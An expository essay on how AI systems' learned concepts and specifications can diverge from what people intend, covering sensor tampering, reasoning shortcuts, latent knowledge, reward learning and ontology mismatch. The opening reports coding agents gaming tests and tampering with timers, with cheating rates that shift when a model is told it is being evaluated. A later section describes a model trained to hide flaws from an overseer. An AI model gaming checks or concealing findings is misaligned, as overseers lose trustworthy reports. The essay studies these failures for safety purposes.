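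Some of the models changed the tests, which is like disturbing a gauge. Zhong and colleagues also cite a case, reported by the evaluator METR, of a model altering the clock that timed its work. Other false passes came from exploiting the tests' limited coverage without changing them. This is closer to a badly chosen definition, like the rule that limited only the average pressure of the tanks. Making the tests read-only therefore prevented only the first kind of false pass. Some models produced far fewer false passes when they could report a faulty task and stop. On a related set of tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent.

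Gui removed the answers from the test environment and counted the models' attempts to find them. Nearly every model tried to obtain the solution instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. If controllers behave similarly, tampering would be most likely in emergencies, when keeping the real pressure down is hardest.

The reported rates depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.5 at zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found rates between 20.8 and 76.1 per cent, with that model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, the highest. All three commercial coding agents in *EvilGenie* (2025) sometimes gamed the checks, and did so far more often when the problem was ambiguous. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the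 safety firm Gray Swan published rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in December 2026. Recent models can evidently do much better than older ones, but low rates need to be interpreted carefully.

A test result is also a kind of sensor reading, and it can change when a model is told that its behaviour is being measured. In a quick and tentative study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of benchmark runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. In one environment, adding one line stating that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but barely affected its predecessor's.

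### Making false readings harder

Engineers usually address this problem by adding sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/*n*, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/*n*². Suppose two gauges on T2 each give a falsely low reading on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will read falsely low on one day in a million. But if a common cause also makes both read falsely low on one day in 10,000, joint failures become about 100 times as frequent.

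If the controller can affect both gauges, their errors can have a common cause, and a score that improves only when both readings are low gives the controller a reason to affect both. Independence is easier to defend if the instruments work differently, for example if one measures the gas directly and another measures how far the steel wall has stretched. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* found a similar benefit in software, where combining three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as combining three identical ones. Keeping one instrument away from the controller entirely also helps. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, false passes fell almost to zero, although the models also did worse on ordinary tasks.

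*Tamper-evident* hardware is designed to reveal interference. A sensor might sit in a sealed housing and attach a cryptographic signature to each reading, so that any later change would show. *Data-NoMAD* (2025) describes a comparable tool for survey research, which can detect changes made to a dataset between collection and analysis but can't establish that the respondents told the truth. Similarly, a signature proves only that a reading came from the sensor. If the pipe between the tank and the sensor is blocked, the sensor will sign an accurate measurement of the pressure in the pipe, which may differ from the pressure in the tank.

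The plant can also compare readings with the world model's predictions, as a runtime monitor does. The three premises of the tank proof are too permissive for this purpose. If *s*₂ sticks at 6 bar with the inlet open, no prediction fails, because the reading never rises by more than 0.2 bar in a second and the controller never gets to closing the inlet and opening the relief valve. Suppose a better model adds that *x* rises by at least 0.05 bar a second at the current rate of flow. A reading of 6 means that *x* is between 5.9 and 6.1. After five seconds *x* must be at least 6.15, so a reading that still shows 6 sets off the alarm.

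The extra premise is useful only if the plant has another sensor to measure the flow. A false reading that happened to rise at the predicted rate would still pass. A model trained to predict readings may also become good at predicting the false ones. Roger and colleagues' predictors did this, so the researchers had to look inside them. And if engineers train the controller to avoid alarms, the alarm becomes another signal it can suppress without making the tank safe.

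### What the gauge contributes to meaning

Calling the reading on T2 false means comparing it with something other than the reading. The gauge shows 6 bar and the pressure is 9, but it makes sense to call the reading false only if "pressure" already refers to a condition of the gas. Observation tampering therefore can't be an example of logical indeterminacy, because if nothing settled whether "pressure" meant the gas or the reading, there would be no fact about whether anyone had tampered. The skeptics are right on this point, and engineers who secure their sensors already understand the difference between the pressure and the reading.

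But tampering is a problem for the skeptics' other claim, that the cable from T2 fixes what *x* refers to. Suppose *s*₂ sticks at 6 bar while the tank fills and bursts, and let *x*₂ stand for the reading itself. The premise that *x*₂ never rises too fast holds because the reading is stuck. The premise about the relief valve holds because the controller never opens it. The premise that *s* and *x* differ by at most 0.1 bar holds because they are the same number. The conclusion that *x*₂ never reaches 8 is also true, so this wrong interpretation fits the sensor data as well as any interpretation could.

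People exclude the interpretation that *x* stands for the gauge reading by using knowledge that doesn't come from the sensor. The designation of *x* mentions the gas in a particular vessel, a technician can attach a reference gauge, and everyone involved knows that the gas strains the steel. Someone who holds the relocation view can reply that a second gauge only adds a second reading, and that *x* might stand for whatever the two gauges jointly show. This is logically possible, but it becomes less plausible as people add instruments that work in different ways, because the actual pressure would explain why their readings agree, which would otherwise be a coincidence.

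If we take *x* to be the sensor reading instead of the pressure, an independent gauge can expose the mistake before the tank bursts, and a controller trained on the reading may act differently from one trained on the pressure. These effects also distinguish the mistake from relabelling the tanks, which leaves every valve and test result unchanged.

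## Can a learned concept fit all the data and still be the wrong concept?

People already know how to measure pressure, so they can use an independent gauge to detect a variable that follows the sensor reading instead of the pressure. There is no such gauge for "pedestrian", so a network has to learn that concept from examples, which often show only what the whole system should do, such as stop or go. Theory and experiments both show that a network can get every one of those decisions right with the wrong concepts. This is the best practical evidence that several meanings of a symbol can fit the data, and that someone can get hurt if the network learns the wrong one.

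### Right decisions from wrong concepts

A *neuro-symbolic* system combines a neural network with written rules. The network takes an image and outputs values for a few named concepts, and the rules derive a decision from those values. A self-driving car might use the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise go". Developers usually have labels for the decisions but not for the concepts, because labeling every concept in every image is expensive. Training therefore corrects the network only when the decision is wrong.

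Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe a network trained on this rule that classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car stops whenever it should, so the training score is perfect. Then someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. A pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light", and the ambulance drives on. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a network achieves the best possible training score with concepts that differ from the intended ones. According to an earlier paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), shortcuts can occur whenever the rules allow a system to derive the right decision from the wrong concepts.

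Shortcuts are closely connected with logic. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a shortcut as an interpretation that satisfies every rule but isn't the intended one. In the car example, "Red light" stands for the set of images that contain a red light or a pedestrian, and "Pedestrian" stands for the empty set. This interpretation makes the rule and all the labels true. Unlike in the example of the relabelled tanks, a physical device computes this interpretation from pixels and acts on the result.

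A proof that relies on a wrongly learned concept can be valid without guaranteeing safety. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that tools for verifying neural networks can now check properties such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road", where a trained network supplies the meaning of "pedestrian". If the output for "Pedestrian" never switches on, that property is true of every vehicle, even one that never stops. The chemical plant's rule about people near the vent has the same weakness. A verifier could correctly prove that no relief valve opens while "Person" is on, and a valve could still open with someone near the vent.

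### Twenty-seven mappings

With two yes/no concepts there are four possible situations: neither hazard, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. The network has four possible outputs with the same names. If it gives the same output for every image of a situation, it has learned a mapping from the four situations to the four outputs. There are 4⁴, or 256, such mappings.

Training on "stop if either holds" excludes most of them. The situation with neither hazard has the label "go", and only the output "neither" leads to that decision, so this situation has one permissible output. The other three situations have the label "stop". Three outputs lead to "stop", so each of these situations has three permissible outputs. The number of mappings that fit every label is therefore

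1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

One of the 27 mappings is the intended one, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for the count, in which a label that *n* outputs lead to contributes a factor of *n*ⁿ. When the task is to add two digits, ten pairs sum to 9, so that sum alone contributes a factor of ten billion.

Some of the 27 mappings are more dangerous than others. Suppose that in an emergency the ambulance goes unless the output includes a pedestrian. Under 15 of the mappings, it would drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation. Under another eight, it would stop for every pedestrian but also stop needlessly at a red light. Under the remaining four, it would always decide correctly.

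More images of the same kind do not help, since the count already assumes correct labels for all four situations, but changing the design does. Suppose one network receives only the image of the traffic light and another receives only the image of the road. The first network's output can depend only on whether the light is red, which leaves four possible functions: always yes, always no, correct, or reversed. The second network also has four, so there are 16 combinations. When neither hazard is present, the car must go, so both networks must output "no". When only the light is red, the road network's input is still an empty road, so it again outputs "no". The car must stop, so the light network must output "yes". By the same argument, the road network must output "yes" when there is a pedestrian. This fixes both functions and leaves only the intended mapping.

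This result depends on the rule as well as the separate inputs. If the labels recorded only whether exactly one of the two hazards was present, both networks could reverse their outputs and every label would still fit.

Developers can also add other kinds of information to the original single network:

| What the developers add | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" situations | 9 |
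| Concept labels for two of them | 3 |
| A requirement that different situations get different outputs | 6 |
| Correct ambulance decisions for all four situations | 4 |

The ambulance decisions force the network to get "pedestrian" right in every case. The network can then be wrong only about the traffic light when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither vehicle's decisions.

Six of the 27 mappings give each situation its own output. These only rename the situations, so someone with a few labelled images could work out afterwards what each output means. The other 21 give the same output to at least two situations, and no renaming can recover the lost distinction. Most shortcuts are therefore classification errors that happen to fit the labels, unlike the relabellings in the permutation argument, which never merge two objects.

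### What trained networks learn

Training might not find any of the 26 shortcuts, so Marconato and colleagues tested whether it would, using three established ways of combining networks and rules. One task was to determine whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s, and another was to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination of bits or digits. For each method, they kept training networks until 30 had come close to the best possible score, then checked the concepts those 30 had learned.

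| Share of networks with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, with each bit or digit processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the network received everything at once, it usually learned shortcuts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that ordinary training can't move a network off a shortcut because the score is already as high as it can be. In one of its examples, a network maps every pair of digits that sums to 10 to the pair 8 and 2, so it never has to learn to read digits.

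Separate processing removed the problem in these two tasks, but it failed when the training data left out most combinations. In another experiment, the networks processed each digit separately but saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, all with two even or two odd digits. One shortcut here reads 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, which leaves their sum at 12. It also reads 1 as 6 and misreads every other digit in a similar way. A network using this shortcut gives the correct sum for every kind of pair in its training data, but it would answer 15 for a 4 and a 1. The three methods' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums and between 0.1 and 0.3 on the digits.

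In theory, labels for the digits 4 and 9 are enough to determine all ten. If a network reads 4 correctly, it must also read 8 correctly because the two add up to 12, and the other even digits follow in the same way. But adding these labels brought the digit scores only to 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2. The scores rose to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6 when the researchers also rewarded the networks for using the whole range of digits. So a network may fail to learn the right concept even when the data rule out all the others.

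A second task can be more informative. On another small set of digit pairs, all three methods scored zero on the digits when they learned only sums, but at least 98 when they learned sums and products together. This is because a misreading that preserves the sum usually changes the product.

Marconato and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on frames from real driving videos, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. When the researchers added concept labels to the training, the concept score rose by roughly 21 points, to about 60, but the action score fell to 68.2. A developer who looked only at the action scores would have preferred the system with the worse concepts. Shortcuts don't explain the whole gap between the action and concept scores, since the concept score was only about 60 even with labels, and some of the labels were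 poor.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) examines whether it is possible to predict where shortcuts will appear. Xu trained networks on several kinds of digit arithmetic and found 94 shortcuts, all where the product of the digits was zero. Zero times anything is zero, so a network can misread the other digit without penalty. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, all the shortcuts moved to 7. Ordinary misreadings could account for much of this pattern, because they would also go unpenalised there. Xu calculated that independent errors would produce 6.2 such cases per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed. At twelve other results, the networks could in theory have confused digits without penalty, but none did. The risk from a possible shortcut therefore depends on the training.

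### Finding the ambiguity before it does harm

Developers can sometimes check a set of rules for shortcuts before they train anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a solver to list every mapping that satisfies the rules. In its opening example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. Eight one-to-one mappings from outputs to digits satisfy these rules. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two mappings, and also fixing the first output as 0 leaves only the intended one.

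Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If two concepts play the same part in every rule, exchanging them changes nothing, as with the tanks that had identical premises in the proof about pressure. A rotation among three or more concepts can survive even when no two can be exchanged. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules. In favourable cases, however, the number of labels needed to remove the shortcuts grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives.

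Engineers who can't list the alternatives can instead look for disagreement between networks, without knowing in advance which concept is right. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a method that trains five to ten networks to fit the same labels in different ways. In the driving example, some might classify pedestrians as red lights and others the reverse, while all agree about green lights. The disagreement shows which concepts the data don't determine, so people can focus on labelling those.

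According to the overview, large models trained on huge numbers of captioned images should avoid some shortcuts, because the captions act as concept labels and as thousands of extra tasks. But the overview also cites studies in which such models missed basic visual concepts, and it notes that existing theory does not cover these models.

### What the model knows and what people would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described eliciting latent knowledge, the wider problem behind the tampering benchmarks, in 2021. It is harder than deciding whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, which anyone can check by looking, because people can't check the answer.

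Suppose a large network predicts the plant's future gauge readings and camera images very well. To do this it may keep track of the pressure in T2 even when the gauge is wrong, somewhere among its internal numbers. Engineers train a second network, the *reporter*, to take those numbers and answer questions such as "Is T2 above 8 bar?" For the training answers, they use cases in which people are confident of the truth. At least two reporters would fit:

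- One translates what the first network has worked out about the pressure.
- The other predicts what a person watching the gauges and cameras would believe.

As long as the gauges and cameras are accurate, the two reporters give the same answers. They differ when the gauge sticks at 6 bar while the tank fills to 9, which is when the owner most needs to know the true pressure. If a case like that enters the training data unnoticed, its label will be wrong, and the second reporter will fit the data better than the first.

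Engineers could address this by creating some of these cases deliberately. They could attach a hidden reference gauge to T2, make the ordinary gauge stick, and label the examples with the reference reading. Training would then rule out a reporter that predicts the beliefs of someone watching only the ordinary gauge, but not one that predicts the beliefs of someone who can also see the reference gauge. That second reporter would go wrong only where the reference gauge misleads people too. Better instruments reduce the range of failures, but they can't eliminate them all if the network can detect things that people have no way to check.

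The problem is still open, and researchers are still building good tests for it. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues published a set of test models in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026). They started with a language model that could find security flaws in short pieces of code and trained it to keep quiet about any flaw that a weaker overseer would miss. The original model found about 71 per cent of the hard flaws in their test set, and the overseer found about 8 per cent. After training, the model still identified the hard flaws in its private reasoning but told the overseer that the code was secure.

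Earlier test models of this kind often revealed the information they were hiding after a few rounds of questions or a little unrelated training, so a method that worked on them might not work on anything else. Finke and colleagues added two further stages of training to make their model resist both. It resisted questioning much better than its predecessors and partly resisted further training, which makes it a more demanding test. But it tests whether a method can get a model to disclose an answer that the model has already put into words. The two reporters pose a different difficulty, because a reporter that hides nothing may still have learned the wrong concept of "above 8 bar".

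### Which preferences explain what people do?

Some developers hope to learn a specification from human behaviour instead of writing one. In *reward learning*, a program observes people's choices and infers a reward function, which scores each outcome by how much people want it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the data do not in general determine a unique reward function.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best action. Some of it matters only in new conditions. A year of quiet operation provides little evidence about what the operators would give up to save a tank in a fire. The most troublesome kind arises because people make mistakes.

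Suppose an operator always vents T2 at 7 bar, although the rule requires it only at 7.5. She may value the extra margin, or she may want to waste as little gas as possible but misread the dial. A program needs to know either what she wants or how she errs before it can infer the other.

A natural suggestion is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that this doesn't work. They described behaviour as the product of two things, a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes all of a person's biases. Any behaviour whatever has at least three very simple explanations:

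- The operator is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, always choosing what she wants least, and she hates everything she does.
- She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.

Each of these is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account, with ordinary human wishes and errors, is likely to be longer. It also has a mirror image that reverses every reward and the planner's use of it. This mirror image is almost as short as the realistic account and predicts the same actions. A machine that learned it and competently pursued its rewards would work against everything the operator cares about.

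Observing the operator further wouldn't help, because the explanations agree about what she does in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the program needs assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour alone, for example that misreading a dial is a mistake and not a preference. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and mostly agree on them, but somebody still has to build them into the program.

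### Could more data settle it?

The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights is a case of *underdetermination by data*, in which several hypotheses fit all the evidence so far but further evidence could in principle separate them. One photograph of a pedestrian at a green light, with a correct concept label, would count against the shortcut, as would a single emergency call with the ambulance. Logical indeterminacy is the stronger claim that even a complete theory which agrees with every possible observation leaves the interpretation open.

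*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known example of the stronger kind from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and Quine argued that each of these fits any evidence the linguist could collect from the speaker's behaviour. Similarly, a car whose concept was "undetached pedestrian part" would always brake at the same moments as one whose concept was "pedestrian", whereas a car whose concept of a red light includes pedestrians would brake at different moments once the rule changed.

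| Ambiguity | What would settle it | When it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Red light or pedestrian | Concept labels or a second task | When someone reuses the concept |
| The model's knowledge or human belief | Cases in which people were wrong and later found out | When the sensors mislead people |
| The operator's wishes or her mistakes | An assumption about what counts as a mistake | When a machine pursues the inferred wishes |
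| Relabelled tanks | No observation | Never, since every valve works as before |

This gives skeptics about the logical worry considerable support. In every harmful case here, a device will do something different from what its owners want. The remedies are labels, extra tasks, separate inputs and better instruments, and engineers can measure how well each works. Nobody needed Putnam's argument to find the shortcuts or remove them. His argument applies equally to every concept, so unlike the count of mappings, it gives no indication that "pedestrian" is at risk in this system while "green light" is safe.

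Defenders of the relocation view can also claim some support here. The skeptics rely on grounding, and labelled examples are one form of it, yet the car in the worked count had faultless decision labels for all four situations and those labels fitted 27 mappings equally well. The remedies also rely on further concepts. Giving one network the traffic light and another the road requires some way to find the traffic light in the image. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that in real driving scenes this takes either hand-drawn boxes, which developers seldom have, or a separate object detector, which makes errors of its own. But moving the question in this way can also leave fewer mappings to choose between. Concept labels for one "stop" situation cut the 27 mappings to nine, labels for a second cut them to three, and labels for the third leave one.

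The two middle rows of the table are awkward for both sides. Data could in principle separate the two reporters, but if the machine understands the plant better than anyone else does, people may never be able to collect those data, so the possibility is of little use to the owner. The operator's preferences fit the distinction even less well. Rival accounts of what she wants are consistent with every observation of what she does, as Putnam's relabellings would be, but unlike with the relabellings, a machine that tries to help her would act differently depending on which account it used.

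## What if the machine's world model has no variable for what we care about?

The driving networks had outputs named "red light" and "pedestrian", and the difficulty was getting each output to match its name. A large model trained only to predict has no outputs named this way, and it may have no variable for pressure, a person or harm. This ontology mismatch is a third candidate for the main obstacle, alongside mis-modelling and observation tampering. It can arise even when the model predicts accurately and every sensor works.

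### Caring about things nobody observes

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that people infer rather than observe directly. Eyes register light, from which people infer trees, cars and each other. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that human values mostly concern latent variables. A woman whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be alive and happy, although she will probably never find out. An assistant that forged a cheerful letter from the friend would change her beliefs without giving her what she wants.

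A person who wants her friend to be happy states that wish in terms of her own world model. Before a machine can act on it, somebody has to work out which functions of which variables in the machine's model, if any, correspond to "friend" and "happy". Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. Some latent variables in a person's model correspond to nothing. For example, a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but no improvement in the machine's model will reveal what would satisfy that wish.

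If the machine adopts the person's world model, it inherits her mistakes and predicts badly. If it keeps its own, the things she values may have no definition there. Asking her to judge the results doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a machine shows the chemical plant's owner pictures of several possible futures and learns from how she ranks them. She will miss a slow toxic leak unless a picture shows it. If the only sign of the leak in a picture is a news report about sick workers, and she ranks that future low, the machine may learn that she dislikes news reports.

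### When the physics changes

The same problem can arise when a single machine's model improves. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes a machine whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. Atoms are not basic objects in the new model, which may not include them, so the old goal no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. Programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this solution because people care about the region itself, and the machine might manipulate those inputs.

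His own proposal is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If *U* gives each old state a value, then *U*(φ(*state*)) gives each new state a value. A computer searches for φ and a map in the other direction that let each model reproduce, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions of sensor readings and the effects of actions.

De Blanc tried this on a machine whose world model is a corridor of four cells. The machine can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Its model is then corrected to a corridor of five cells. The best map from ten runs matched the two left ends and the two right ends, and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The right end therefore kept its value of 1, and every other cell had a value of 0.

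The ends were easy to match because a sensor identifies them in both models. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, the same map would have assigned a value of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle cell. Nothing in the original goal implies that the middle cell is half as good. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it works only for models with few states.

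A better-known example is a machine told to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, since diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. In *ontology identification*, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so the machine's model treats carbon as a basic type of object and its goal counts objects of that type. The machine then finds evidence of nuclear physics. The commonsense fix is to redefine carbon as any atom with six protons in its nucleus, but nobody has a general formula for making such changes. If the machine could only consider universes made of basic atoms, its simplest explanation would be that a vast computer, itself made of such atoms, was simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

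Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties in this example. The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find diamonds in the machine's model. The latter difficulty is likely to arise first, because a machine may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. The chemical plant already has this difficulty if its pressure is hidden among several hundred numbers inside the model.

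A finer model also raises questions that didn't arise under the old one. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't settle whether it counts. Similarly, the rule *x* ≤ 8 assumes that each tank has a single pressure. A model that represents the gas point by point has no single pressure for a tank, and if vapour ignites in T2, a pressure wave could put 12 bar on one wall while the opposite wall is at 5. The owner would want the rule to cover the highest pressure on the steel, because she knows the rule is meant to prevent a burst. A translation method that looked only for the best match to the old *x* might use the average.

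### A world model made of quantum fields

In an online debate about how much a machine's variables could differ from human ones, the participants imagined a machine that predicts everything by calculating the behaviour of quantum fields. No real computer could do this, but the example makes the disagreement clear.

The pessimists argue that human concepts would be present in such a model but unused. The model simulates the fields that make up people, so it also contains, in some form, the concepts in their brains. But the machine doesn't need the concept of a company to predict anything. If the owner tells it to run her company in a way she would accept, somebody has to specify "company" and "accept" in terms of fields, which nobody can do. Answering questions well wouldn't prove that the machine uses human concepts, because it could just predict which answers the grader will mark as correct.

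The optimists reply that prediction tasks would force the machine to use human concepts. If it models the world as quantum fields, then to predict the next word of a philosophy book it has to simulate the philosopher and extract the words from the simulation. Training would constantly test that extraction. The machine could then predict whether people would call something a company, and could translate its owner's instruction into its own terms. Similarly, physicists who know relativity can still solve school mechanics problems in Newton's terms.

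The pessimists answer that this works only while there is a real person to predict. Once the machine is in use, nobody will review most of its actions, so "would she accept this?" is then about a review that never happens. The machine must rely on the substitute for her judgement that it learned, which may match her judgement in every training case but differ elsewhere. The optimists see this as just the familiar risk that a system fails to generalise, which doesn't depend on strange variables.

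As the optimists argue, predicting human text probably requires some usable representation of human concepts, since language models already discuss companies and consent fluently. But that doesn't determine which of the two reporters the owner would get. A machine could translate perfectly between quantum fields and human speech and still report only what the control room believes about T2.

### Natural latents

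There is also evidence that mismatches are less common than the quantum example suggests. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words could refer to. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to arrive at similar representations. Wentworth and Lorell study when such agreement is guaranteed.

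They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions matter for a latent variable Λ:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

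A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Suppose Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short. If Alice's variable is redundant, *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain the information needed to work it out. Bob's variable accounts for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, because *X*₁ trivially satisfies mediation, and he can use *X*₂ for the same reason. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever he chooses, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

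Temperature is an approximate example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any region much larger than a molecule has nearly the same temperature. Given that temperature, the detailed states of two distant regions are almost independent. Any model that explains why the regions' temperatures match must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if it has no variable by that name.

During normal operation, an engineer could work out the pressure in T2, *x*, from the gas in either the upper or lower half of the tank. If a learned model's internal numbers account for everything the two halves have in common, those numbers determine *x*. This result gives substantial support to skeptics of the worry about logical indeterminacy, because it identifies conditions under which a model must contain the information we care about, even if it has no explicit variable for it.

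The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin that could have any bias with equal probability. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Once the result of one batch is known, the average uncertainty about the other is 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. Almost all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities. For those coins, predicting the second result is close to guessing. A small average error can therefore hide a large error near a boundary, such as a safety limit.

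The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂ and on what to expect from them, although they can disagree about everything else. Natural latents do not always exist. If vapour ignites in T2, the upper half no longer reveals the pressure in the lower half, so redundancy fails and the guarantee no longer holds in the emergency it was needed for. The missing friend's happiness may never satisfy redundancy, because there may be no two observations that would each settle it. Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists. The people who need the translation still have to find that function and work out which words refer to which natural latents.

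### Variables made of sentences

LawZero's proposed design, *Scientist AI*, builds its variables out of natural language. Each variable is a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", with the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Given a statement *y* and context *x*, the predictor returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), Bengio contrasts this with older probabilistic models, in which a variable gets its meaning from labelled examples. In Scientist AI, the text is supposed to supply the meaning. Because statements share words and grammar, the predictor should be able to handle statements that never appeared in its training data.

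People often write things that are false, so Bengio and colleagues distinguish "X is true" from "someone wrote X" in the training data. They use the first form only for direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proven statements. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward enters the data only as something the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025.

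A predictor trained on such records might still learn only what people tend to write. To prevent this, whenever a record states that somebody wrote X, training has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Suppose a record states that the operator wrote "T2 is at 6 bar". Either the tank was at 6 bar, or the gauge had stuck at 6 while the pressure rose above 8 bar. The second explanation has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Another record states that a neighbour reported a loud whistle from the plant, and such a report is 100 times as likely if the pressure was above 8 bar. The odds of high pressure therefore rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9 per cent, whereas a predictor that imitated the operator would still give 6 bar.

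The system can convert a probability into "true" if it is close to 1, "false" if close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With cut-offs at 5 and 95 per cent, the answer to "T2 was above 8 bar" would be "unknown". This differs from *noprediction*, which the system returns when its guardrail blocks an answer as too dangerous. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

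The wording of the factual records also matters. If the gauge on T2 sticks, "the gauge on T2 showed 6 bar" is still true, but "the pressure in T2 was 6 bar" could be false, and the predictor would learn that false record as a fact. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the process that converts raw data into records, but not a finished algorithm, and they accept that the process may occasionally make errors.

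### Will the sentences keep their meaning?

Naming a variable "T2 is above 8 bar" doesn't guarantee that the neural network's answers will track the pressure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that, given enough data, the most probable explanations will typically include facts about the world, not only facts about what people say. They also assume that the predictor will not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify it.

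Their argument for both is that a statement has to fit a lot of evidence at once, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by many authors. A deviant meaning would need extra complexity to fit it all, which would make it less probable. This is a good reason to expect that "T2 is above 8 bar" won't come to mean "the operator would write that T2 is above 8 bar", because operators contradict one another and the tank's pressure explains what many of them write. The argument is weaker when everybody makes the same mistake and no measurement exposes it, since "X is true" and "people believe X" then fit the records about equally well.

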